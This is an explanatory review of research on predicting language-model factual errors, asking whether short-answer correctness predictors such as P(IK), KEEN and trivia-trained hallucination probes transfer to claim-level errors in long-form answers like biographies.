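# Do short-answer correctness predictors anticipate errors in long-form generation?

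## Predicting one answer, one claim or a whole response

A correctness predictor is a method that scores, without looking the answer up, how likely a language model's answer is to be right. Researchers have developed these predictors mostly on short factual questions. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) gives a typical example: "Where was Napoleon born?", with "France" as the accepted answer. A short-form answer like this states one fact, usually in a few words. It is right or wrong, and a program can grade thousands of such answers to provide training data for a predictor.

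Suppose a user now asks the same model for a biography of Napoleon. This calls for a long-form answer, a paragraph or more that makes many factual claims. It will probably give his birthplace along with dates, battles, marriages and offices, and some of these may be wrong even if the birthplace is right. It would be useful if a predictor trained on short questions could also warn of errors in the biography, because long answers are expensive to grade. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) put the cost of human checking at $4 per biography. Whether the predictor can do this depends partly on what it is used to predict about the biography, and there is more than one option.

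### P(IK) and P(True)

Most later work refers back to a predictor from the AI company Anthropic. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate P(IK), the "probability that I know". The model computes this pre-generation score from the prompt alone, before writing any of its answer.

The training questions came from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia with reference answers. For each question, the researchers drew 30 answers from the model at temperature 1, which is random enough for the answers to differ, and a program compared each one with the reference. If 20 of the 30 were right, for example, the question went into the training set 30 times, 20 labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". A model trained on that mixture does best by predicting about 0.67, the share of correct answers, so the yes-or-no labels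 together act as a soft label. The prediction comes from a "value head", an extra output alongside the one that predicts the next word. The researchers read it at the last token (word or piece of a word) of the question, and they fine-tuned the whole model along with the new head.

P(IK) therefore estimates how often the model would be right if asked the same question many times. This frequency is usually a fair proxy for knowledge, but not always. For example, a model that picks integers from 1 to 100 at random will be right about three times in four when asked for a composite number in that range. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses P(IK) to mean the measured share of correct answers among 20 samples, without a trained head. Here it always means the trained estimate.

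Kadavath and colleagues also studied P(True), which scores an existing answer. They showed the model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and took the probability that the model assigned to "True". The Napoleon question has one P(IK) whatever the model writes, but its P(True) depends on the proposed answer and can be high for "Corsica" and low for "Paris". P(True) improved on short-answer tasks when they first showed the model five of its own attempts at the question. The gain was smaller for code and worked mathematics, where answers are longer. More recent work keeps the same division. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), for example, includes an "answerless" setting, in which the predictor uses the prompt to estimate whether a named model will answer correctly.

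A probe can produce a similar score with less computation. It is a small classifier or regression trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Training the probe leaves the model unchanged. Gottesman and Geva's probe, which they trained on questions about entities and then tried on biographies, has the form σ(θ·z), where z is a list of activations, θ is a list of learned weights, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on activations taken after the model has read a question and before it produces a token, so these probes closely resemble P(IK). In models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, probes trained on trivia also predicted success on other sets of factual questions.

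That last result concerns transfer, which is how well a predictor performs on a kind of data it was not trained on. Kadavath and colleagues measured transfer with AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random correct item above a random incorrect one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. They counted a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers to it were right. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave the following results.

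| Test task | What decides whether an answer is right | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | match with the reference answer | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | the number | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA (fill in a missing word) | the word | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | whether the function passes its tests | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | the final number | 0.624 | 0.752 |

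The four training tasks in the last column are all the listed tasks except GSM8K, so GSM8K tests transfer in both columns. Training on trivia alone helped the model somewhat in predicting whether it would answer arithmetic questions correctly, but rather little for missing-word questions. Larger models generally transferred better. The probabilities transferred less well than the rankings. On tasks outside the training data, P(IK) was mostly too low, and on LAMBADA it was low for nearly every question.

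None of these tests involved text that makes many factual claims. Kadavath and colleagues describe code and GSM8K as long-form tasks, but each item gets only one verdict. A GSM8K solution can run to several lines of working, yet the grader checks only the final number. They named calibrated confidence in long-form dialogue as an eventual goal but did not pursue it, so the 2022 results cannot settle the question about the biography.

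In another experiment from the same study, the researchers took two models of equal size with different training data and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them could answer. On questions that only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409; on questions that only B got right, the averages were 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. P(IK) therefore carries some information about the particular model, but the margin is only about six points, and much of the rest of the score may reflect how hard or obscure a question is for models in general. Information about obscurity could well help forecast the overall quality of a biography, but it would help less in finding a false sentence within it.

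### Grading a text claim by claim

A biography does not come with a single reference answer. Min and colleagues dealt with this by grading its parts, and their method, FActScore, has become a standard way to measure the accuracy of long answers. It begins with generation: the model receives a prompt such as "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. The next step is to split the text into atomic claims, statements that each carry one fact and that a reader can check alone. Sentences are too coarse for this, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in the study mixed supported and unsupported information. The last step is to check each claim against Wikipedia. The score for the response is its factual precision:

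factual precision = number of claims that the source supports ÷ number of claims in the response

A model's FActScore is the average of this figure over the prompts it answers. In the original study, human annotators corrected a machine's initial split of each biography into claims and checked the claims. The biographies contained 26 to 41 claims on average, depending on the system. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

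The formula gives every claim the same weight, and "supported" means supported by the chosen source, which is not quite the same as true. It also ignores what a response leaves out. A two-sentence biography with no errors has perfect precision, so *FACTSCORE* recommends reporting the number of claims and the refusal rate alongside the score. *FactCorrector* (2026) describes the common remedy of combining precision with a measure of recall. This measure is the number of supported claims divided by a target number K, capped at 1.

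Biographies are a narrow genre, and many later experiments also use LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed answers on a wider range of subjects. *IUQ* (2026) reports that LongFact has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, from chemistry to historical events. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the prompts ask either about particular objects, such as a person or a place, or about broad concepts. To check the answers, *IUQ* kept 50 prompts whose subjects have Wikipedia articles and followed the FActScore procedure, while OpenAI used another of its models, o3, with a web browser.

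Error rates have fallen sharply since 2023. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* reports that gpt-5-thinking, without web access, got 3.7% of claims wrong on FActScore prompts, and 1.1% and 1.4% on the two halves of LongFact. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 58.3% for ChatGPT because the graders differ, but the change in scale is clear. A predictor for such a model has to find a few false claims among many true ones.

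### Three things to predict

If we treat claims as the unit, we can state exactly what a predictor might be used for, with notation from *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026). A response consists of claims c₁ to c_N. Each claim has a label z, which is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if it is not, and the predictor may give each claim a confidence p between 0 and 1.

The answer to a short question makes one claim and gets one label, and the predictor estimates whether that answer is right. P(IK) and P(True) were built for this task.

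For a long response, one can try to predict factual precision, the share of its claims that are correct, which is the average of the claims' labels. This requires only one number per response, which can be predicted from the prompt alone. If the predicted precision is low, a developer might have the model search for sources or decline to answer.

The other long-form target is whether a given claim is right. Predicting this requires scores that can vary between claims in the same response. A pre-generation score for "Write a biography of Napoleon" cannot do this, however accurate it is, because it is a single number for a biography with perhaps thirty claims. P(True) looks better suited because the model can score each finished claim separately. Min and colleagues tried something similar, giving a model one claim at a time with the words "True or False?" and no other information. When ChatGPT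 judged claims from its own biographies, it accepted so many that the estimated precision was 90.1%, compared with 58.3% from human annotators. This test used true-or-false verdicts rather than probabilities, so a graded score might still have tended to rank correct claims above incorrect ones.

A grader can estimate the share of supported claims in a response accurately and still misjudge individual claims. Min and colleagues found this with their automatic graders, which do have access to Wikipedia. ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported ones. A smaller model, combined with a second statistical check, made more mistakes on individual claims, but these largely cancelled out, and its estimate of the overall share was closer to the human figure for two of the three systems.

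A fourth target is whether the whole response will be correct. This seems the most natural extension of P(IK), but it works badly because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of claims. Suppose a response makes twenty independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all twenty are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 35 claims, roughly the length of a ChatGPT biography in 2023, it is 17%. For a twenty-claim response to be free of error 95% of the time, each claim would need to be right 99.7% of the time. At ChatGPT's 2023 precision, practically every biography would count as incorrect, so a predictor could score almost perfectly by always forecasting failure.

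This calculation makes the simplifying assumption that errors are independent. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) mainly found that models can get a fact right when asked for it alone and wrong within a longer answer, but it also examined runs of right and wrong answers. In replies that covered five questions at once, accuracy rose from a 30% baseline to 57% after four correct answers in a row, and fell from 45% to 24% after three errors. Some of this may reflect topics that a model knows well or badly. Either way, errors cluster, which raises the chance of an error-free response above 36%. If all twenty claims were always right or wrong together, that chance would be 95%. If instead every response contained exactly one error in twenty claims, precision would still be 95%, but no response would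 be error-free.

Published results show that accuracy per claim can improve much more than accuracy per response. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.4, on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. Individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but responses contained an error only 3% less often, because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response. Error rates also depend on which errors are counted. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 12.7% of o3's claims had a minor or major error, while 22.0% of its responses had a major error.

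### Measuring success on long answers

AUROC needs items that are either right or wrong, so it suits single answers and single claims. The share of a response's claims that are correct can take any value from 0 to 1, so researchers generally use correlation for it. Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. It does not measure whether forecasts are too high or too low overall. For example, forecasts of 40%, 50% and 60% for responses that are 70%, 80% and 90% accurate have a correlation of 1.

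AUROC can also mislead when researchers pool the claims from many responses. For example, a predictor might score two biographies of twenty claims each, giving 0.9 to every claim in the first, where 18 are correct, and 0.3 to every claim in the second, where 6 are correct. Its AUROC is 0.81 over all forty claims but 0.5 within either biography, because all the claims there have the same score. The predictor distinguishes the more accurate biography from the less accurate one, but it has no within-response discrimination, the ability to tell true claims from false ones in a single response.

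## A probe trained on questions about an entity, tested on its biography

Gottesman and Geva ran the most direct test of whether a predictor trained on short questions also works for biographies. Their probe, KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of ENtities), scores a person or thing from the name alone. They trained it to predict how many short questions about an entity a model would answer correctly, then compared its scores with the factual precision of the same model's biographies. The correlation was about 0.6, so KEEN's scores partly predict which biographies will be inaccurate. They cannot identify which claims in a biography are false, because each biography gets only one score.

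### From a name to a score

To score Napoleon, the researchers gave the model the words "This document describes Napoleon" and recorded its activations at the last token of the name. GPT-2, one of the models they used, splits the name into "N", "ap" and "oleon", so the last token is "oleon". The model reads from left to right, so this is the first point at which it has the whole name. The researchers put other words before the name because activations at the very start of a text have peculiarities that could distort the score.

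Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token. KEEN uses the lists from three neighboring layers about three quarters of the way through the model, which in a 40-layer model are layers 29, 30 and 31. Earlier interpretability research had found that models gather many facts about an entity in this region. Gottesman and Geva rescaled each number to run from 0 to 1 across the entities in their data, then averaged the three lists into a single list z. The score is σ(θ·z), and training picks the weights θ that minimize the squared difference between the score and the target.

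Separate probes were trained to predict the share of short questions about an entity that the model answers correctly and the factual precision of the biography the model writes about it. For example, Pythia 12B answered 67% of 12 questions about George Washington correctly, and 74% of the 35 claims in its biography of him were correct. One of the false claims was that he attended the College of William and Mary.

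The questions cover 3,472 entities from PopQA, a collection of factual questions, with about 5.3 questions per entity. Gottesman and Geva generated them from templates such as "Who was the director of [name]?" and accepted an answer if it contained the right name or phrase for at least one wording of the question. The biographies are of 500 people from what Gottesman and Geva call the "unlabeled" part of the FActScore data, so the biographies' grades presumably came from an automatic grader. Only one of these people is among the entities used to train the question probe. Many of the training entities are not people; only 977 have a question about place of birth, while 1,196 have one about a director. Moving from the questions to the biographies therefore changes the subject matter as well as the length of the answer.

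### The transfer result

When Gottesman and Geva trained and tested KEEN on questions, its correlation with accuracy ranged from 0.58 for LLaMA 2 13B to 0.68 for Pythia 6B. They reported results for six models, all from 2023 or earlier, and left out a seventh, Vicuna 7B, because its accuracy was poor and its behavior inconsistent. They had biographies written by only two of the six, Pythia 12B and Vicuna 13B.

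The next table gives correlations with the precision of those biographies. Probes trained on biographies were tested on held-out biographies, while probes trained on questions were tested on all 500. Gottesman and Geva compared KEEN with simpler versions of itself, with probes that read other parts of the model, and with the number of views of the entity's Wikipedia page.

| Predictor | Pythia 12B, trained on biographies | Pythia 12B, trained on questions | Vicuna 13B, trained on biographies | Vicuna 13B, trained on questions |
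|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEN, using activations directly | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| KEEN, with activations converted to scores for each word in the vocabulary | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| KEEN, using only the 50 most influential words | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Probe on the last attention output | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Probe on the last feed-forward output | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
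| Wikipedia page views (no training) | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

The question-trained probe transfers to biographies, scoring 0.60 for Pythia and 0.62 for Vicuna. This is almost as good as training on biographies for Vicuna, but clearly worse for Pythia. The paper's text gives the transfer result as 0.60 to 0.62, which is right for the version that uses activations directly, but the vocabulary version reached only 0.57 for Pythia.

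The table also qualifies the paper's statement that the other probes consistently do worse than KEEN. When both were trained on biographies, the attention probe equalled KEEN for Pythia and came within 0.01 of it for Vicuna. KEEN's advantage over that probe appears mainly in transfer. The 50-word version is easier to interpret but transfers badly. For Pythia, its score fell from 0.72 to 0.40, below that of raw page views. Perhaps the words that best predict accuracy on questions about films and songs don't predict accuracy about people well.

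### How much a correlation of 0.6 is worth

A correlation of 0.6 means that a straight-line forecast explains 36% of the variance (0.6 squared), but the typical error shrinks by only 20%. If precision varies between biographies with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the best straight-line forecast from KEEN would still be off by about 16. Ranking is easier. If scores and precision follow a joint normal distribution, then of two people picked at random, the one with the higher score will have the more accurate biography about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That could be good enough for deciding which requests should trigger a web search, but not for establishing that a particular biography is accurate.

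KEEN's raw scores are also on the wrong scale for biographies when the probe is trained on questions. Taking square roots of the mean squared errors that Gottesman and Geva report gives typical errors of 27 points for Pythia and 22 for Vicuna, compared with 12 and 20 for probes trained on biographies. For Pythia, the biography-trained probe's error and correlation together imply that precision in the held-out set has a standard deviation of at most about 19 points. If the full set of 500 is similar, predicting the average precision for everyone would have been more accurate than using the transferred scores unadjusted. P(IK)'s rankings likewise transferred better than its probabilities. A developer could fix the scale by grading a modest number of biographies and refitting, though this would use up some of the effort saved by training on questions.

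The study may also have measured the correlation less precisely than its stated sample size suggests. The paper reports transfer figures for all 500 people, but gives a p-value of about 0.00002 for Vicuna's correlation of 0.62. With 500 people, the p-value would be below 10⁻⁵⁰, but the reported value fits a sample of about 40. With a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from roughly 0.38 to 0.78, compared with 0.56 to 0.67 for 500 people. The p-values may be wrong, but it would be unwise to rely on small differences between the probes until someone repeats the analysis. The first version of the paper called the transfer correlation "strong", and the later version calls it "moderate to strong".

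### Fame as a rival explanation

A model is likely to write more accurately about Napoleon than about a minor politician, because it has read more about Napoleon. KEEN might be detecting little more than this difference in exposure. The low correlations for raw page views on the held-out biographies, 0.36 and 0.37, are weaker evidence against this than they seem, because Pearson's correlation measures linear relationships and page views are extremely uneven. A person with ten million views does not have a biography a hundred times as accurate as that of a person with a hundred thousand. Taking logarithms deals with this by turning equal ratios of page views into equal steps.

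According to a footnote in the later version of the paper, using a thresholded logarithm of page views raised the correlation for Vicuna's biographies from 0.37 to 0.65, compared with 0.66 for KEEN trained on biographies. KEEN reportedly remained better in every other setting, but the footnote gives no figures for them. For Vicuna, a public statistic that requires no access to the model did about as well as a probe trained on biographies. It also did slightly better than the question-trained probe, which had a correlation of 0.62, although that figure comes from the larger set.

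Other research makes this unsurprising. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Pythia 12B answers questions about more frequent entities more accurately, again on a logarithmic scale. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found an average rank correlation of 0.70 between page views and the probabilities that 22 models assign to entities' names, so page views capture much of the models' familiarity with names.

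KEEN seems to measure something besides fame. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B separately on Wikipedia paragraphs about each of 20 entities. Accuracy on questions about the chosen entity rose by 0.16 on average, and its KEEN score rose by 0.18. They did not retrain the probe, and the entities' page views had not changed. But the paragraphs presumably repeat the entity's name many times, so part of the rise could come from exposure to the name rather than from the new facts.

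The closest later study has similar results, although it uses one-sentence answers instead of biographies. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asked twelve newer models to identify Polish people and cities, some real and some invented, and trained probes to tell popular names from invented ones. In two of the models, Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B, the probe's score still helped predict wrong answers after adjustment for page views and entity type. On average, methods that examined the finished answer predicted errors better.

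The same study suggests that the signal depends on the model. In models adapted to Polish, the probe's score rose with the popularity of real entities, with average rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.57. In the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, the correlation was never above 0.11. The probes for those models could distinguish real names from invented ones but hardly separated famous people from obscure ones.

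Fame may also matter less to the precision of the strongest models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested three groups of 200 entities, from obscure to popular, measuring popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about each. GPT-5.4's precision barely changed across the groups (75.7%, 74.5% and 79.2%), though the model recalled many more facts about popular entities. DeepSeek V3.2's precision was 51.2%, 51.0% and 63.0%. A predictor that mostly tracks fame would predict little of the variation in precision for a model like GPT-5.4. KEEN's 0.6 was measured on models whose accuracy probably varied more from person to person, and it may not hold for current ones.

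### Stored knowledge and known entities

Gottesman and Geva found that fine-tuning on one entity also lowered the model's accuracy on 256 other entities they tracked, while the KEEN scores for those entities stayed roughly constant. (The paper's introduction says these scores decreased too, but the results section does not.) After one run of training on passages from Adil Shamoo's Wikipedia page, accuracy on questions about an entity named "The Deep" fell from 71% to zero, while its KEEN score went from 0.51 to 0.52.

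They attribute this to facts that were still present in the middle of the network but no longer reached the output. To check, they copied activations from layers 20 to 23 of the fine-tuned model into layer 30, skipping the layers between, and accuracy for "The Deep" returned to 71%. The test was lenient because it counted a question as correct if copying from any of the four layers produced the right answer. For "A Whole New World", accuracy was 40% before fine-tuning and 80% after the copying, so some of the recovery probably comes from having four attempts. Still, the results fit the idea that KEEN measures what a model has stored about an entity. A long answer can go wrong even when the model has the knowledge, and KEEN would then overestimate the answer's accuracy.

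In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a possible mechanism for this kind of signal. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into features, many of which have a recognizable meaning. They counted an entity as known if the model, Gemma 2, got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. At the last token of the name, the same position KEEN uses, some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, a known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and an unknown-entity feature on "Michael Joordan". The best features worked for basketball players, films, cities and songs alike.

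Artificially increasing the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question in a test set about unknown entities. It could also make the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Increasing the known-entity feature led the model to invent details about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. Part of the effect occurs through attention, which brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Certain attention components extract facts from the entity's name, and they attended to the name less when the unknown-entity feature was strong.

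Writing each fact in a biography requires the same kind of retrieval as answering a short question. A feature that regulates retrieval could therefore affect both short and long answers, which would explain why KEEN transfers. This is an inference, because Ferrando and colleagues' experiments used short prompts, different models and a simpler target than KEEN's. Their results also suggest that recognizing an entity is separate from answering correctly about it. To predict errors among the questions the model attempted, they looked for other features after the question and just before the answer. The best one for the chat model Gemma 2B had an AUROC of 0.73.

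In the experiment that preceded the twelve-model study, Brzezinka's *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) compared how well four Polish models recognize names with how accurately they describe the people named. Probes separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99, even in the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters. Yet under strict grading, that model described none of 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, and the largest, with 11 billion parameters, did so for only 19. Small models often identified the athlete correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. A familiarity score does not detect this kind of error, because the model does recognize Lewandowski.

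*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found similar errors in LLaMA 3 8B. For the most popular subjects, 52% of answers were correct, and another 14% were false even though the model's internal activity closely resembled correct recall. For the least popular subjects, such errors made up 1% of answers.

### One score for every claim

Gottesman and Geva write that KEEN might estimate that a model will be 55% truthful about Napoleon, but it can't show that the model lacks a specific fact, such as which military academy he attended. KEEN also can't score a question with no entity, such as "How does exercise influence mental health?", so it doesn't cover many of the explanations that people ask for.

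Even a perfect version of KEEN would have the first limitation, and a pooled AUROC can hide it, as noted earlier. Counting pairs of claims shows how. Suppose that 18 of 20 claims are correct in one biography and 10 of 20 in another, and that every claim gets its biography's true precision, 0.9 or 0.5, as its score. The 28 correct claims and 12 false ones make 336 pairs:

- In 180 pairs, the correct claim comes from the better biography and the false one from the worse. The correct claim has the higher score.
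- In 20 pairs it is the other way round, and the false claim has the higher score.
- In the remaining 136 pairs, both claims come from the same biography and have the same score. Each tie counts as half.

The pooled AUROC is (180 + 68) ÷ 336, or about 0.74, against 0.5 within either biography.

The problem also arises with repeated answers to one question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example in which a score has an AUROC of 0.9 when all questions are pooled but 0.5 within each question. To fix this, it calculates AUROC separately for each question that has both right and wrong answers, then averages the results. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) uses a related measure, which is how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong answer to the same question. Either measure would suit biographies, with claims in place of answers.

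The difference matters when the predictor is used to remove errors. In the example, 30% of all claims are false. Deleting the worse biography lowers this to 10% but also removes 10 of the 28 correct claims. The predictor can't lower it further, because it gives the two false claims in the better biography the same score as the 18 correct ones. Even when every item has its own score, filtering can discard many correct answers. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) found that reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers.

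It is possible to calculate how high a pooled AUROC can go with no within-response discrimination. If all responses have the same number of claims and the predictor forecasts each one's precision exactly, then

pooled AUROC = ½ + D ÷ [4m(1 − m)]

Here m is the average precision, and D is the average gap in precision between two responses drawn at random with replacement. In the example, m is 0.7. Half of all draws pick the same biography twice, with a gap of zero, and the other half have a gap of 0.4, so D is 0.2 and the formula gives 0.74 again. More realistically, suppose precision is roughly normally distributed with a mean of 58%, which was ChatGPT's average in 2023, and a standard deviation of 20 points. D is then about 0.23 and the pooled AUROC about 0.73. A detector with a similar AUROC over claims from many biographies may only be separating more accurate biographies from less accurate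 ones.

A model is more likely to get some facts about an entity right than others. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found wrong-answer rates of 37% to 47% on questions about founding years, but less than 1% on questions about capitals. An entity's prominence helped models much less with dates than with names, which suggests that each fact has to appear often enough in the training data, even if the entity is prominent. A biography of a famous person could therefore have a wrong date next to several correct names.

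Mixed cases like this are common. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, tested Gemma 2 2B on facts about 3,669 footballers, films, cities and songs. For 1,865 of these entities, about half, the model recalled some facts and missed others. Ferrando and colleagues excluded part of this group from their labels by dropping any entity with exactly one correct fact.

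Tamoyan and colleagues trained their probes on prompts that name a relation as well as an entity, such as a film and its director, so the score can differ from fact to fact. The AUROC was about 0.90 for both Gemma 2 models and 0.85 for Pythia 12B. This task is easier than predicting whether an answer is right, because the probes separate facts whose correct words rank among the model's top 500 candidates from facts whose correct words fall in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary.

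The 0.90 is also a pooled figure. As a rough check, suppose the model recalls half of the facts about each partly known entity, and the other entities are split equally between fully known and fully forgotten. The formula then gives 0.87 for a score that depends only on the entity. Prompts that name a relation may well let a probe distinguish between facts about the same entity, but the pooled result does not show that they do.

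## Trivia-trained error detectors tested on detailed long answers

KEEN gives every claim in a biography the same score. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score each name, date and citation separately, so they could in principle show which details are false. The probes read each token as the model writes it, so they flag errors as they appear rather than predicting them in advance, as P(IK) and KEEN do.

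To measure transfer, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on Llama 3.1 8B using either short trivia answers or long, detailed ones, then tested each version on both. On trivia, probes trained on long answers had an AUROC less than 0.05 below that of probes trained on trivia. On long answers, the trivia-trained probes were about 0.10 behind, regardless of how many training examples they had. Training on trivia helps to find errors in long text, but it is a poor substitute for training on long text.

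### Labeling entities and scoring tokens

The long answers came from LongFact, a set of prompts that often produced vague answers, and LongFact++, a set about ten times as large that the researchers built to get more checkable detail. LongFact++ has roughly 20,000 questions on narrow topics, 500 requests for biographies, 1,000 requests for research summaries with references, and 500 questions about American court cases. Every prompt asked for as many specific details as possible, which probably makes errors more common than in ordinary use.

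Obeso and colleagues labeled the answers using another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, which could search the web. It picked out people, organizations, places, dates, quantities and citations, and marked each one as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two as errors. An entity must also be right in its context. If a biography wrongly states that George Washington attended a particular college, the college's name is an error even though the college exists.

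These entities differ somewhat from atomic claims. Splitting a text into atomic claims usually means rewriting it, which breaks the link between a claim and the tokens the model produced. Entities keep that link, but some errors are not contained in a single entity. For example, a sentence can state a false relationship between two real people even though neither name is wrong. In such cases Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946".

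The probe has the same form as KEEN but gives every token its own score:

pᵢ = σ(w·hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the list of activations at token i, taken from layer 30 of the model's 32, and b is a constant learned along with the weights w. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final token, "02", is wrong, and averaging over the phrase would lower the score. Training begins by treating every token in a false entity as false, then gradually shifts to using only the entity's highest token score. By the end, training requires a high score on just one token of a false entity but low scores on every token of a correct one.

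In these tests, Claude's labels also marked where each entity began and ended. A working system would have to find these boundaries itself. *Features as Rewards* (2026) does this with a probe that predicts whether a token belongs to the same entity as the token before it, then uses a second probe to predict whether the resulting entity is false.

### How well the trivia-trained probe does on long answers

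The paper's text gives the gap on long answers but not the AUROC of each probe. The main experiment allows a rough estimate: linear probes trained on a mixture of long and short answers had an AUROC of 0.85 on LongFact. If the probes trained only on long answers came close to that, the trivia-trained ones reached about 0.75. Perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned a lower probability to the tokens it generated, scored 0.76 on the same task without any training. Training on trivia may therefore have produced a detector no better than perplexity.

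Obeso and colleagues also pooled the entities from all the answers. The trivia-trained probe's 0.75 is barely above the 0.73 reached in the earlier example by a score that could not tell correct entities from incorrect ones within an answer. The probe might be doing little more than telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

The long-trained probe is harder to explain this way. If 70% of entities are correct on average, a score that cannot separate true from false details within an answer could reach 0.85 only if it predicted each answer's precision perfectly and precision had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. For Pythia's biographies, the standard deviation was at most about 19 points. The long-trained probe therefore probably does separate true from false details within the same answer.

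### Untrained signals also weaken on long text

Some of the trivia-trained probe's difficulty comes from the task itself. The next table shows AUROC for two signals that need no training and two kinds of probe trained on a mix of long and short answers. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A LoRA probe adds small sets of trainable weights to the model, so training also changes the activations the probe reads.

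| Score | Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B, LongFact | Llama 3.3 70B, TriviaQA | Llama 3.3 70B, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Token entropy | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Linear probe | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| LoRA probe | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Every score falls on long answers, but the untrained signals fall the most. On trivia, token entropy does slightly better than the linear probe for the 8B model. For the same model, semantic entropy, which measures how much resampled answers differ in meaning, drops from 0.91 on trivia to 0.72 on long answers.

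One likely reason is that a model writing a long text can be uncertain about what to mention next as well as about the facts. After "Where was Napoleon born?", the model has to name a place, so if it spreads its probability over several places, it is probably unsure of the answer. After "In 1796 he", a biography could go on to his marriage or his Italian campaign, so entropy is high even if the model knows both facts. A trivia-trained probe may have learned to detect something like entropy, which works well on trivia and much less well in a biography. That would explain why the probe's estimated AUROC is so close to those of perplexity and entropy, but Obeso and colleagues do not report how closely the scores agree on individual entities.

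In *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found the untrained signals to be even weaker. Using 223 correct and 223 false claims from Llama 3 8B's LongFact answers, they tested many ways of combining the probabilities or entropies of a claim's tokens, including versions restricted to entities. None was reliably better than guessing. They suggest that these numbers reflect confidence in a claim's wording more than in its truth. They also used atomic claims that the model had extracted from its answers, while Obeso and colleagues scored entities in the original text, which may explain part of the difference.

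Asking the model about its own text also works less well when the text is long. Obeso and colleagues pointed to a sentence in the model's previous reply and asked the model whether it contained a hallucination. AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 for trivia, but 0.58 to 0.68 for sentences from long answers. Fine-tuning the models on this task helped only slightly.

The trivia test is easier than it looks, though, because it leaves out questions on which the model is inconsistent, which are probably the hardest to classify. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. They did not filter the long answers this way, so part of the fall from 0.94 to 0.74 probably comes from the choice of questions.

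In a later study, *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) avoided that filter and still found a large drop in performance. They trained detectors to classify whole responses, and counted a LongFact++ answer as bad if at least 10% of its labeled entities were unsupported. Their own detector keeps the strongest value of each learned feature across all the tokens of a response. For Llama 3.3 70B, its AUROC was 0.94 on TriviaQA and 0.74 on long answers. The AUROC of a probe that read only the last token fell from 0.93 to 0.63.

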